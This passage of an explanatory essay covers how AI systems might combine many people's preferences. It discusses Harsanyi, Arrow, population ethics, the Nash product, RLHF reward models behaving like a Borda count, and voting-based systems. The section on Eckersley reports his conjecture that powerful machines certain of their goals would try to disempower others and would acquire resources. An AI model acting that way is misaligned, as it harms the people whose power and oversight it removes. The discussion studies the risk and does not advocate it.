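The constant $c$ makes no difference to the ranking.

To see why, suppose a city has two residents. One budget gives them utilities of 1 and 0, a second gives them 0 and 1, and a third gives both of them 0.5. A coin toss between the first two budgets gives each resident an expected utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and the third budget. The city must then be indifferent too, so $W$ for the third budget is halfway between its values for the first two. The same reasoning works for lotteries with any odds and any number of people. If one set of utilities is a weighted average of others, its $W$ must be the same weighted average of their $W$ values, and only a weighted sum has this property.

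The assumptions about the group are more controversial than they look. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond pointed out that if two people have equal claims to something only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to the first person. A weighted sum with equal weights scores both options the same. Hibbard's compromise breaks Harsanyi's conditions in another way. With the square root, the budget that gives both residents 0.5 scores about 1.41 and the coin toss scores 1, so the city would strictly prefer that budget even though neither resident does.

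The theorem also doesn't show how much better off anyone is. Its numbers represent choices between lotteries, so the swimmer's numbers could reflect her dislike of risk as well as how much she gains from each outcome. Someone who thinks a group should maximise total welfare needs a further argument that these numbers measure welfare.

Most importantly for a machine, the theorem doesn't supply the weights. It permits a weight of 1 for one resident and 0 for everyone else, which is the dictatorship Hibbard wanted to avoid. A stronger condition rules this out by requiring the city to prefer any option that some resident prefers and nobody opposes. Every weight must then be positive, but one could still be a million times as large as another.

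Suppose two residents want a road and a third wants a park. Each gives their preferred project a utility of 1 and the other 0, so the road wins by 2 to 1. If we multiply the third resident's numbers by 3, the park wins by 3 to 2. As with the swimmer and her neighbour, changing the scale changes the result, even though each resident would still make the same choices.

Harsanyi's answer was to imagine someone who has an equal chance of becoming any member of the society and ask what they would choose. But this person still has to decide whether being the park-lover without a park is worse than being a driver without a road, which is the interpersonal comparison the weights were supposed to express.

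### Arrow's theorem

A city might try to avoid comparing people by using only their rankings. The Marquis de Condorcet found a difficulty with this in 1785, which Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates with three people and three options. In the city, it could look like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident X | Pool | Library | Clinic |
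| Resident Y | Library | Clinic | Pool |
| Resident Z | Clinic | Pool | Library |

Two out of three residents prefer the pool to the library, two prefer the library to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the pool. Majority voting therefore gives the city a cycle instead of a ranking.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that take the rankings of a finite group of people, over three or more options, and always return a complete and transitive ranking for the group. He wanted such a rule to meet four conditions:

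- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. This condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's preferences decide the group's every time.

Arrow's theorem states that no rule can meet all of them. The Borda count, for instance, always produces a ranking but violates independence.

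Adding utilities avoids Arrow's impossibility result only by using information that he excluded. His independence condition lets a rule use the fact that the swimmer prefers the pool to the library, but not how strongly. A sum violates the condition as he wrote it, since multiplying the third resident's numbers by 3 reversed the result without changing anyone's ranking. But a sum satisfies a weaker version, under which the group's ranking of two options can depend on everyone's *utilities* for those two. It also meets his other three conditions unchanged.

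To be added, utilities must be comparable between people as well as cardinal. Cardinal means that the relative sizes of the differences between one person's utilities are meaningful. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds if utilities are cardinal but can't be compared between people. Adding requires only a common unit, not a common zero point, because adding 10 to all of one person's utilities raises every option's total by 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

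Scoring everyone's worst option 0 and their best 1 gives a common unit, but not a neutral one, because the result can depend on options nobody wants. Suppose the city adds a waste incinerator to the choice between the road and the park. The two drivers hate the incinerator so much that the park rises from 0 to 0.7 on their scales, while the park-lover thinks the incinerator is exactly as bad as the road, so her scores don't change. The park's total rises from 1 to 2.4 and the road's stays at 2, so the park now wins.

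| | Two drivers, each | Park-lover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Park | 0.7 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Incinerator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The park now ranks above the road, although nobody has changed their mind about either. This violates even the weaker version of independence. Whoever draws up the list of options could therefore influence the result without changing anyone's utilities. Hibbard's simulated people choose their own numbers, but they face a similar problem if they judge each future against the best and worst they can imagine.

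### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Suppose the swimmer gives the pool's old roof a 0.9 probability of lasting the winter, and her neighbour gives it 0.1. She wants to keep the pool, and he wants to replace it with a car park. Each assigns a utility of 1 to getting their way and 0 to not getting it.

If the city tosses a coin to choose between the pool and the car park, the swimmer and her neighbour each have an expected utility of 0.5. The city could instead agree to keep the pool if the roof lasts and build the car park if it fails. The swimmer believes the roof has a 0.9 chance of lasting, while her neighbour, who wants the car park, believes it has a 0.9 chance of failing. Both prefer this plan to the coin toss because each expects a 0.9 chance of getting what they want.

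Andrew Critch and his co-authors worked out what such agreements imply for a machine that acts for several people over time. Suppose the machine follows a plan that cannot be improved for one person, by that person's own beliefs, without making it worse for another by theirs. In general, the machine then has to change their weights as events unfold, multiplying each person's weight by the probability they gave to what actually happened:

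$$w_i^{\text{new}} \propto w_i \times P_i(\text{event})$$

The swimmer and her neighbour start with weights of 0.5 each. If the roof lasts, her weight is multiplied by 0.9 and his by 0.1, which gives $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 for her and 0.1 for him. If the roof fails, her weight is 0.1 and his is 0.9.

This happens because a person's expected utility already multiplies what she gets in each event by how likely she thinks the event is. A plan that maximises the weighted sum at the start therefore favours her in the events she expects and her neighbour in the events he expects. Fixed weights would miss some plans that both of them prefer.

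If they disagree in the same way about a second, independent event and the swimmer is right again, her weight becomes almost 0.99. Someone who gave an event a probability of zero would permanently lose all influence if it happened. The neighbour would lose his say over car parks because he was wrong about a roof, even though he needs to park as much as before. It's also unclear how much their initial agreement should count, since they agreed only because they had different beliefs about the roof, and at least one of them was badly wrong.

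Hibbard's design avoids these questions by separating predictions from values. The machine predicts what will happen, and the simulated people only rate the results, so their weights can stay equal. But the machine might then choose a plan that every resident expects to be worse than another. If its forecasts are much better than theirs, they may benefit, though they would not have agreed to the plan beforehand.

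### Decisions that affect who exists

Even if everyone's welfare were measurable on a common scale, adding utilities and averaging them could give different answers when a decision changes how many people there are. The city's housing policy, for example, affects how many families can live there, and a health service may have to choose between funding fertility treatment and extending lives.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, used results from population ethics to argue that powerful AI systems should not have a utility function in the usual sense. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius had proved several theorems showing that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy certain intuitions that most people share. A simple one involves populations like these, in which any welfare above 0 means a life worth living:

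| Population | Number of people | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 90 |
| B | 1,000, plus 99,000 others | 91, and 1 for the others |
| C | 100,000 | 2 |
| D | 100,000 | 3 |

B seems no worse than A, since the original people are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living. C seems at least as good as B, because it is perfectly equal and has more total welfare. D is clearly better than C, since everyone in it is better off. This makes D better than A. But many people think that a thousand flourishing lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, which makes A at least as good as D.

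A machine that adds welfare violates the last judgement, because D's total is 300,000 and A's is 90,000. One that averages welfare violates the first, because moving from A to B lowers the average from 90 to 1.9. Eckersley argues that combining the two with a fixed exchange rate does not help much, because a rate that looks sensible for today's population could let the total outweigh the average in a much larger one.

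He also considered three defences of a single function. The first is that a machine could learn the function from people's judgements, but those people share the conflicting intuitions, so any complete ranking it learns must still violate one of them. The second is that present systems are too limited for this to matter, but hospitals and other bureaucracies already make such trade-offs on a small scale. The third is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as do some philosophers who think D is better than A. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build any of these conclusions into a powerful system while people disagree so much about them.

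He proposed making the machine's objective uncertain. In one version, the machine ranks outcomes only partially and treats some pairs as incomparable. He proved that at least two comparisons in a cycle like this one must be left open, because if only one were missing, the others would settle it by transitivity.

In the other version, the machine assigns probabilities to different complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the $n$ judgements in the cycle, so the judgements' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. At least one of these probabilities must therefore be $1/n$ or more, which is 25 per cent or more in the example.

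Neither version specifies what the machine should do when its objectives conflict. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a better option, and concedes that none is ideal. Maximising the average of the possible functions would not help, since that average is itself a single function. His proposal has one advantage over the uncertainty in an assistance game, which is that more data about people would not remove the conflict. A machine with a partial ranking would therefore not become certain merely by studying them for longer.

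Eckersley also conjectured that powerful machines that are certain of their open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, while machines with uncertain goals will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. He compared the first kind of machine's certainty to the moral certainty of totalitarian movements. He didn't prove either conjecture, and the second seems doubtful. If all of a machine's possible goals require more resources, it has reason to acquire resources even when it is uncertain which goal is right.

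### Choices that come before the sum

Baum argues more broadly that society has no single set of combined values for an AI to follow. The combined values depend on whose values count, how the AI's designers measure them, and how they aggregate them.

Even if the system worked these things out for itself, for example by asking people who should count, the designers would first have to decide whom to ask, how to ask them and how to combine the answers. Baum's example is women's suffrage, which male voters first had to approve in countries such as the United States. In Hibbard's design, too, the designers would write the first list of who counts, though he suggested that the people already counted could decide by consensus whether to include new kinds of beings.

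Standing, meaning whose utilities are counted, can change the result more than any refinement of the arithmetic. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and a rule that copied the usual voting age would exclude all of them. Parents may speak for their children, but nobody has a comparable role for people who will live centuries from now, who could vastly outnumber people alive today. Animals on factory farms would gain a great deal from being counted, while farmers and consumers might lose. AI systems pose a special difficulty because someone could copy one a billion times. Giving every copy a vote could leave humans with almost no influence, but if the copies deserved a vote, it would be hard to justify denying it to all of them because they are numerous.

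*Measurement* is a problem even for adults who can speak for themselves. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses compared with present ones. Annual discount rates in the studies ranged from −6 per cent, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which the future does not matter at all. Some of this variation came from how the researchers measured the rates. A city deciding whether to repair the pool roof now or leave a larger bill for later could justify either choice by picking a study that supports it.

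People's actions also don't always match their opinions. An environmentalist may drive fast while believing that everyone should drive slowly to save energy. A self-driving car would speed if it learned from her driving, but not if it learned from her answers to a questionnaire. Baum notes that designers might pick the method whose result they consider better, but then they are making the ethical judgement they hoped to leave to society.

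*Aggregation* raises the problem of comparing how strongly people feel, and some people do not accept that their values have a finite strength. One person may think that nobody should ever pollute beyond a certain limit, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. The system cannot add these values if it records both as infinite, but making them finite would misrepresent what these people believe.

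Baum concludes that designers cannot avoid ethical decisions by deferring to society, and that they might do as well to choose an ethical theory directly. Baum seems right on the first point, but on the second underrates the difference between making a few decisions about procedure and making all the decisions about outcomes. The designers also don't have to make the initial choices themselves. An elected council could decide whose values the city's system counts and how it measures them, and could revise those decisions later. Residents could then vote out the people who made the choices, though the choices still would not be neutral.

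### Multiplying instead of adding

Adding utilities is so common that people who do it often don't defend the choice. One alternative is to multiply them. The result, called the *Nash product* after the mathematician John Nash, favours compromises that leave nobody with very little, because one small utility makes the whole product small.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which rule better matches people's judgements. They asked American adults to imagine that a health department was choosing between three proposals, each of which would help three equally large groups by different amounts. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper visits. In one scenario, the proposals would cut the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

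| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours proposal two, and the product favours proposal three. Participants chose the proposal they considered the "best compromise". Some saw only the numbers, and others also saw charts showing the sum as an area, the product as a volume, or both.

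When the two rules disagreed and participants had no charts, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. With charts, 145 to 165 of 216 answers matched the product, depending on the type of chart, and at most 38 matched the sum. Participants who saw only the area chart, which might have nudged them towards the sum, still chose the option with the highest product 165 times. They also preferred the product to maximising the smallest benefit, and to versions of the sum with a penalty for inequality.

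The answers without charts are less reliable. When both rules favoured the same proposal, people without charts chose it in only 56 of 132 answers, not far above the third expected from random guessing. They may have found the numbers hard to compare.

A more serious difficulty is that the experiment specified benefits in dollars, days, minutes and years, not in utility. A participant might think that the first $51 off a medical bill helps a family more than the next $50, and could then choose proposal three by converting the dollars into utilities and adding them up. Moore and colleagues note that maximising the product is equivalent to adding the logarithms of the benefits, and a logarithm, like Hibbard's curve, rises more slowly as its input grows. Asking for the "best compromise" may also have encouraged participants to look for something every group could accept. The results are good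 evidence that people dislike proposals that leave one group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence about how they would combine utilities.

Intuitions about three proposals also can't show how often the choice of rule matters. The sum and the product gave different results less than 1 per cent of the time in the scenarios whose benefits were all 1, 51 or 101, but about 17 per cent of the time when benefits were drawn at random from 1 to 101.

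An advantage of the product over the sum is that nobody has to find a common unit. Tripling one resident's numbers triples the product for every option, so the ranking stays the same. But the ranking does depend on where each person's zero is. Suppose one option gives two residents gains of 1 and 9 over what they have now, and another gives them 3 and 4. The products are 9 and 12, so the second option wins. If we instead measure the first resident's gains from a starting point 10 units worse, the gains become 11 and 9 under the first option and 13 and 4 under the second. The products are now 99 and 52, so the first option wins.

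In bargaining, the zero is usually what each person gets if there is no agreement. For the pool, this could mean that this year's budget continues, that every resident gets an equal share of the money, or that the city provides no services at all. Each of these favours different people, so choosing one is a political decision.

### Deep democracy

John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, proposes making powerful AI follow a process that responds to every person's whole value function. AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. John contrasts his proposal with current elections, in which 51 per cent of people can get everything they want and the rest nothing. Under deep democracy, the outcome would depend on both how many people care about something and how much they care.

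He presents this as the next-best option for people who might like an AI to follow their own values. They may lack the power to arrange that, think it would be wrong, or see that if everybody tried, there would be a destructive race to build an AI first. Sharing influence guarantees each person's values some place in the future, however unusual they are. It also hedges against moral error, because no single moral theory controls everything. And if a few kinds of outcome are far more valuable than all the others, a shared future has a good chance of containing at least some of them.

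In the city, the swimmer might care intensely about an hour in the pool each morning, while most residents slightly prefer longer clinic hours. A majority vote would close the pool, but a system that weighed how strongly people feel might open it for a few hours a day and still pay for most of the extra clinic hours.

Readers objected that the proposal was nearly good by definition, since hardly anyone opposes responding to everybody's values and the description leaves out the trade-offs that any particular system has to make. The proposer suggested something like the Nash product, in which people rate outcomes on a common numerical scale and the system chooses the outcome with the highest product of ratings. People with exactly opposite values would largely cancel each other out, but most disagreements allow a compromise. For instance, people who want to spread wild nature to new places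 could agree to include measures that reduce the suffering of wild animals.

One problem with this was choosing the starting point. One reader had tried using Nash's method to divide a budget between moral outlooks. When the starting point was an equal share of the budget for each outlook, there were often no deals to make, because each share could already fund what that outlook ranked highest. When the starting point was a neutral zero, compromises appeared, but many of the outlooks would have been better served by their own share of the money. He granted that starting points were a problem, especially with many people and many options, and said he hadn't thought about it much.

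Another critic argued that trade already lets people express in detail how much they want things, and that redistributing wealth might achieve more than a central system for combining values. That approach would work better for many private goods than for a pool, which the city either keeps or closes for everyone. The same critic doubted that a company would ever choose one set of values for its AI, since most systems carry out specific instructions for many users.

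Deep democracy also starts with a decision about whom to include. He accepted that this was unavoidably a value judgement and expected people to argue over it politically. If only adult humans had a say at first, he hoped that those who cared strongly about animals could use their influence to give animals standing too. Whether animals gained standing would then depend on how much the people already included cared about them.

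## One reward model for many raters

Companies already train chatbots on the combined preferences of many people. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), produces a function, called a reward model, that scores any answer the chatbot might give. The reward model is the closest thing in everyday use to a single inferred utility function, although it ranks answers to questions rather than states of the world.

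### From comparisons to a score

Training starts with a language model that can already write plausible answers. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. After many such comparisons, developers fit a reward model that gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. They assume that a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

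This is the Bradley–Terry formula, the two-option case of the noisily rational formula from inverse reinforcement learning. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. If A's score is higher by 1, she picks A 73 per cent of the time. The developers set the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

They then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for departing too far from the original model. Ideally, the probability that the trained chatbot gives answer $y$ is proportional to

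$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as random errors about a shared truth. That is reasonable if the raters are checking arithmetic, but less so if they have different values.

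Suppose people ask a chatbot whether their city should keep its old swimming pool. Answer A recommends keeping it, answer B sets out the case for each side, and answer C declines to discuss it. Sixty per cent of raters want a recommendation and rank A over B over C. The other 40 per cent think a chatbot should stay neutral and rank B over C over A.

### Why the score follows the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that a single score fitted to a mixed group of raters ranks answers by their Borda count. They assumed unlimited data, every pair of answers compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

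The proof is short. Let $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, so that the Bradley–Terry probability of $y$ beating $z$ is $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$. At the best fit, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference to how probable the recorded choices are. Setting that derivative to zero for answer $y$ gives

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

The right-hand side takes the share of raters who prefer $y$ to each rival answer and adds these shares up, which gives $y$'s Borda count. The left-hand side adds up the shares that the scores predict. The fitted scores must therefore match each answer's total, but they can still mispredict individual comparisons.

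Adding one half to each side treats every answer as tied with itself. The left-hand side then becomes $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)$ is the sum of $\sigma(t-r(z))$ over all answers $z$. This function is the same for every $y$ and rises with $t$, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

For the three answers about the pool, the results are:

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count | Fitted score |
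|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the pool | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 0 |
| B: both sides | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| C: declines | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | −1.2 |

A beats each of its rivals by 60 to 40, but B gets the highest score. The fitted scores imply that only 43 per cent of raters prefer A to B, although 60 per cent do. An overestimate of how often A beats C offsets this error.

Training can make a chatbot give one answer almost every time, even if that answer scores only slightly higher than the next best. If the original model gave the three answers equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the trained chatbot gives B 51 per cent of the time and A 38 per cent. If $\beta$ is 10, it gives B 95 per cent of the time and almost never gives C. Halpern and colleagues call the general problem *preference collapse*, in which a chatbot gives mostly a few high-scoring answers even though the reward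 model supports a wider range.

If the developers leave C out, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. The choice between A and B therefore depends on whether C is included, even though nobody ranks C first, which violates the independence condition in Arrow's theorem.

### Compromise or mistake?

There is a good case for choosing B, because nobody ranks it last, while 40 per cent of raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower but stronger support. Critics of the rule reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

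B may also have the higher average utility. Suppose each rater gives their favourite answer a utility of 1 and their least favourite 0. A's average is then 0.6. B gets 1 from the 40 per cent who prefer it and some number $b$ from everyone else, so its average is $0.4 + 0.6b$, which is higher than A's if $b$ is more than one third. But we can't infer $b$ from the comparisons, because A's supporters rank B second whether they like it almost as much as A or hardly more than C.

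Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many comparisons it has. In their example, a chatbot helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and the other 20 per cent gain 10. Mentioning it would raise average utility by 1.2, but 80 per cent of users would prefer the answer that leaves it out.

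The fitted score ranks answers by average utility if raters' utilities vary around the average in the same way for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, since a system that catered to whichever group feels most strongly would be dangerous.

Raters can exploit the rule too. If A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, they lower B's Borda count without affecting A's. In the example, A wins once slightly more than a third of its supporters do this.

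The result also depends on how many versions of each answer the developers collect. Language models often produce several paraphrases of the same answer. Suppose the data contain four versions of A that raters like equally. Each version has a Borda count of 2.7, from three ties with the other versions and two wins by 60 to 40. B's count is 2.6, so A wins, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide how to measure closeness.

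B is therefore a defensible compromise, but the method is harder to defend because the result depends on which other answers the developers happened to collect. The developers also may not realise that they have chosen a voting rule.

### Agreement that the score can miss

In a 2024 position paper, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, when their raters disagree. Researchers in this field judge voting rules by whether they satisfy certain axioms, as Arrow did. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied the approach to reward models and concentrated on two axioms:

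- *Pareto optimality*: if every rater prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majority's verdicts on all the pairs fit together into one ranking, the scores give that ranking.

The pool example violates the second axiom, because the majority's verdicts give the ranking A, B, C and the scores give B, A, C. It satisfies the first axiom, as the Borda count always does, but that guarantee assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score. A real reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen, so it calculates scores from features of the answers. Changing how it weighs one feature therefore changes many scores at once.

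Ge and colleagues studied *linear* reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. They proved that fitting such a model with the Bradley–Terry formula, or any of a wide range of similar methods, can violate both axioms.

Their proof uses answers with two unnamed features, which we can call detail and warmth. Three of the answers have these values:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
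|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 0 | 0 |

A majority of raters like detail and care a lot about warmth, so they rank the answers long, medium, short. The rest dislike detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank them short, medium, long. The raters therefore split in the same proportions on every pair of answers. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives detail a positive weight and warmth a weight of zero, because equal steps in detail already fit the results as well as any single score can.

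The next step is to add a version of the short answer that is slightly less detailed and very slightly warmer. Everyone prefers it to the original, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed. But the reward model's score reflects only the lost detail, so the new version scores lower. The full proof also adds near-copies of the other two answers. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong value in the published version, but they say it can be corrected and the result stands.

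Replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting restores majority consistency, but not Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues proved that no linear method that uses only majority verdicts can guarantee Pareto optimality. They designed a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only answers that a linear model could put there without contradicting any unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other answers. This rule satisfies both axioms, but assumes that each rater's own ranking fits a linear model. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform existing training methods.

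More flexible models do not necessarily solve the problem. Nasipuri and colleagues report that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) showed that both axioms can still fail when scores depend on products and powers of the features, up to a fixed degree. Pareto optimality holds if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, but developers cannot always control this.

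Nasipuri and colleagues also measured how often a linear model reverses real people's preferences. They used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. Groups of five people had each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic of debate. The team sampled 500 of these rankings exercises and fitted linear models with 768 features:

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All reversed |
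|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

Their method penalises reversals directly, but they counted reversals on the same preferences they had used to fit the models. The results show that a linear model could have matched nearly all of these preferences, but not that the new method would do better on new questions.

Agreement that safety comes first is more robust. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, considered raters who want different things but all put safety above everything else. With unlimited data and unrestricted scores, a single reward model ranks every safe course of action above every unsafe one. On other matters, it can follow one group entirely if that group supplies a large enough share of the data. In the pool example, if $p$ is the share of raters who want a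 recommendation, A's Borda count is $2p$ and B's is $2-p$. Once $p$ passes two thirds, the scores match that group's ranking exactly, and the other raters no longer affect the order.

### Cycles and finer distinctions

Raters' preferences between three answers can form a Condorcet cycle, like the one among the pool, the library and the clinic in the previous section, where every majority was two thirds. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show why no score can reproduce it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-thirds majority requires the preferred answer to score $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, higher than the other. The three differences would add up to 2.08 around the cycle, but score differences around a cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, as if the raters had no preferences.

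The cycle may be hidden if a reward model's internal representation is the same for two of the answers, but the model then loses information about what raters prefer. A finer representation distinguishes all three answers, but no scores can reproduce the cycle in the raters' preferences. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into these two parts and tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and preferences between chatbot conversations. As the representation became finer, the error from lost information fell and the error from inconsistent preferences rose.

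The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A finer representation can always reproduce a coarser one's scores, so it need not do worse. Where the total error rose as detail increased, something besides the cycles, such as imperfect fitting, probably contributed. It is more certain that better features cannot remove all of the error when raters' combined preferences form a cycle.

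*Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a chatbot without using scores: one whose answers raters would prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other chatbot. In the cycle above, that chatbot gives each answer a third of the time. If one answer beats every rival, as A does in the pool example, the chatbot always gives that answer.

Nash learning also has a better worst case. Suppose raters' utilities lie between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ measures how reliably they pick the answer they like better. Halpern and colleagues report that, for large $\eta$, the average utility of the best available answer can be at least about $\eta$ times that of the answer Bradley–Terry training favours. Nash learning limits this ratio to about $\eta/2$, the best guarantee possible when each rater supplies one anonymous comparison. But in the pool example it always selects the answer that the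 60 per cent prefer, even if B would give raters more utility on average.

### How much current training relies on one score

In 2026, research papers still described a single score as the norm in RLHF. Halpern and colleagues, in a survey published in June, say that learning from human feedback usually produces one score for everyone. Nasipuri and colleagues, writing in October, say that reward models typically turn many raters' judgements into a single score. Both papers describe the method in general, so they do not show how much any particular company's latest model depends on it.

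Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The problem remains, because the chatbot's own probabilities then act as the score. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) notes that both methods often assume that all raters have the same preferences. Developers can also have an AI compare answers using a written constitution, but then someone has to combine people's views about what the constitution should say.

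Halpern and colleagues add that many prominent systems take a majority vote among raters on each pair before fitting the scores. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat. In the pool example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A now wins, although the raters and their opinions have not changed.

### Several scores, one decision

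Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range indicates that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, affects how people judge the answer.

The researchers tested this on a public dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The models had no information about which standard applied to each pair. The researchers measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. They also measured how often its scores matched raters' judgments of which answer to a harmless question was more helpful.

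| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The safety improvement came from judging each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its range, not from the range alone. This method penalises answers that do very badly by either standard, which is sensible when an answer might explain how to build a weapon. But if a city judged its budgets this way, a small group that hated a budget could block it, and any budget that closed the pool or cut the clinic's hours might fail.

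Another approach is to train several reward models, one for each group of raters with similar preferences. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the groups' preferences as separate goals and looks for policies that cannot be improved for one group without becoming worse for another. In the pool example, the method rules out C because everyone prefers B, but it doesn't choose between A and B, where the raters disagree.

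A chatbot can often leave that choice open. It can show both answers, let the user pick, or give different answers on different occasions. Personalisation goes further by learning a reward model for each user. Since few people supply enough comparisons to train a model from scratch, the usual method learns a small set of common tastes and estimates how much weight each user gives them. The swimmer could then get a recommendation while her neighbour got a neutral summary. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

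Better questions would help with both problems. If raters split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer each answer. One comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population if those preferences have a fairly simple structure. Developers could then maximize average utility or the product of utilities, or pursue some other goal.

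They would still have to choose the goal, and a city cannot give each resident a different budget. Even with an accurate reward model for every resident, the council would need a rule for combining them. It could add up the models' scores, or have each model predict its resident's vote and count the predicted votes.

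## Predicting people's votes instead of asking them

A city that uses predicted votes builds a separate model of each resident and counts the votes the models predict. A rule such as the Borda count needs only each resident's predicted ranking of the options, so nobody has to decide how one resident's gains compare with another's. Elections also become very cheap because they don't require polling stations. The swimmer's city could hold thousands of votes a year, covering every line of its budget.

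### A vote among 1.3 million models

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a system of this kind for self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. In one example, the car must either crash into a wall, which would kill the three people inside, or swerve into a man and his dog who are crossing against the lights. Philosophers have not agreed on principles for such cases, so the researchers proposed following society's preferences. The system would decide only if there was no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

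The team began with people's choices on Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do in 13 dilemmas per session. The data covered 1,303,778 people and 18,254,285 choices, or about 14 each. Each option had 23 features, including whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many of them were, for example, female doctors, elderly men or dogs.

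Next, the team fitted a linear scoring model to each person's choices, with a weight for each feature. If $\beta$ is a person's list of weights, the predicted probability that she picks option $x$ over option $z$ is

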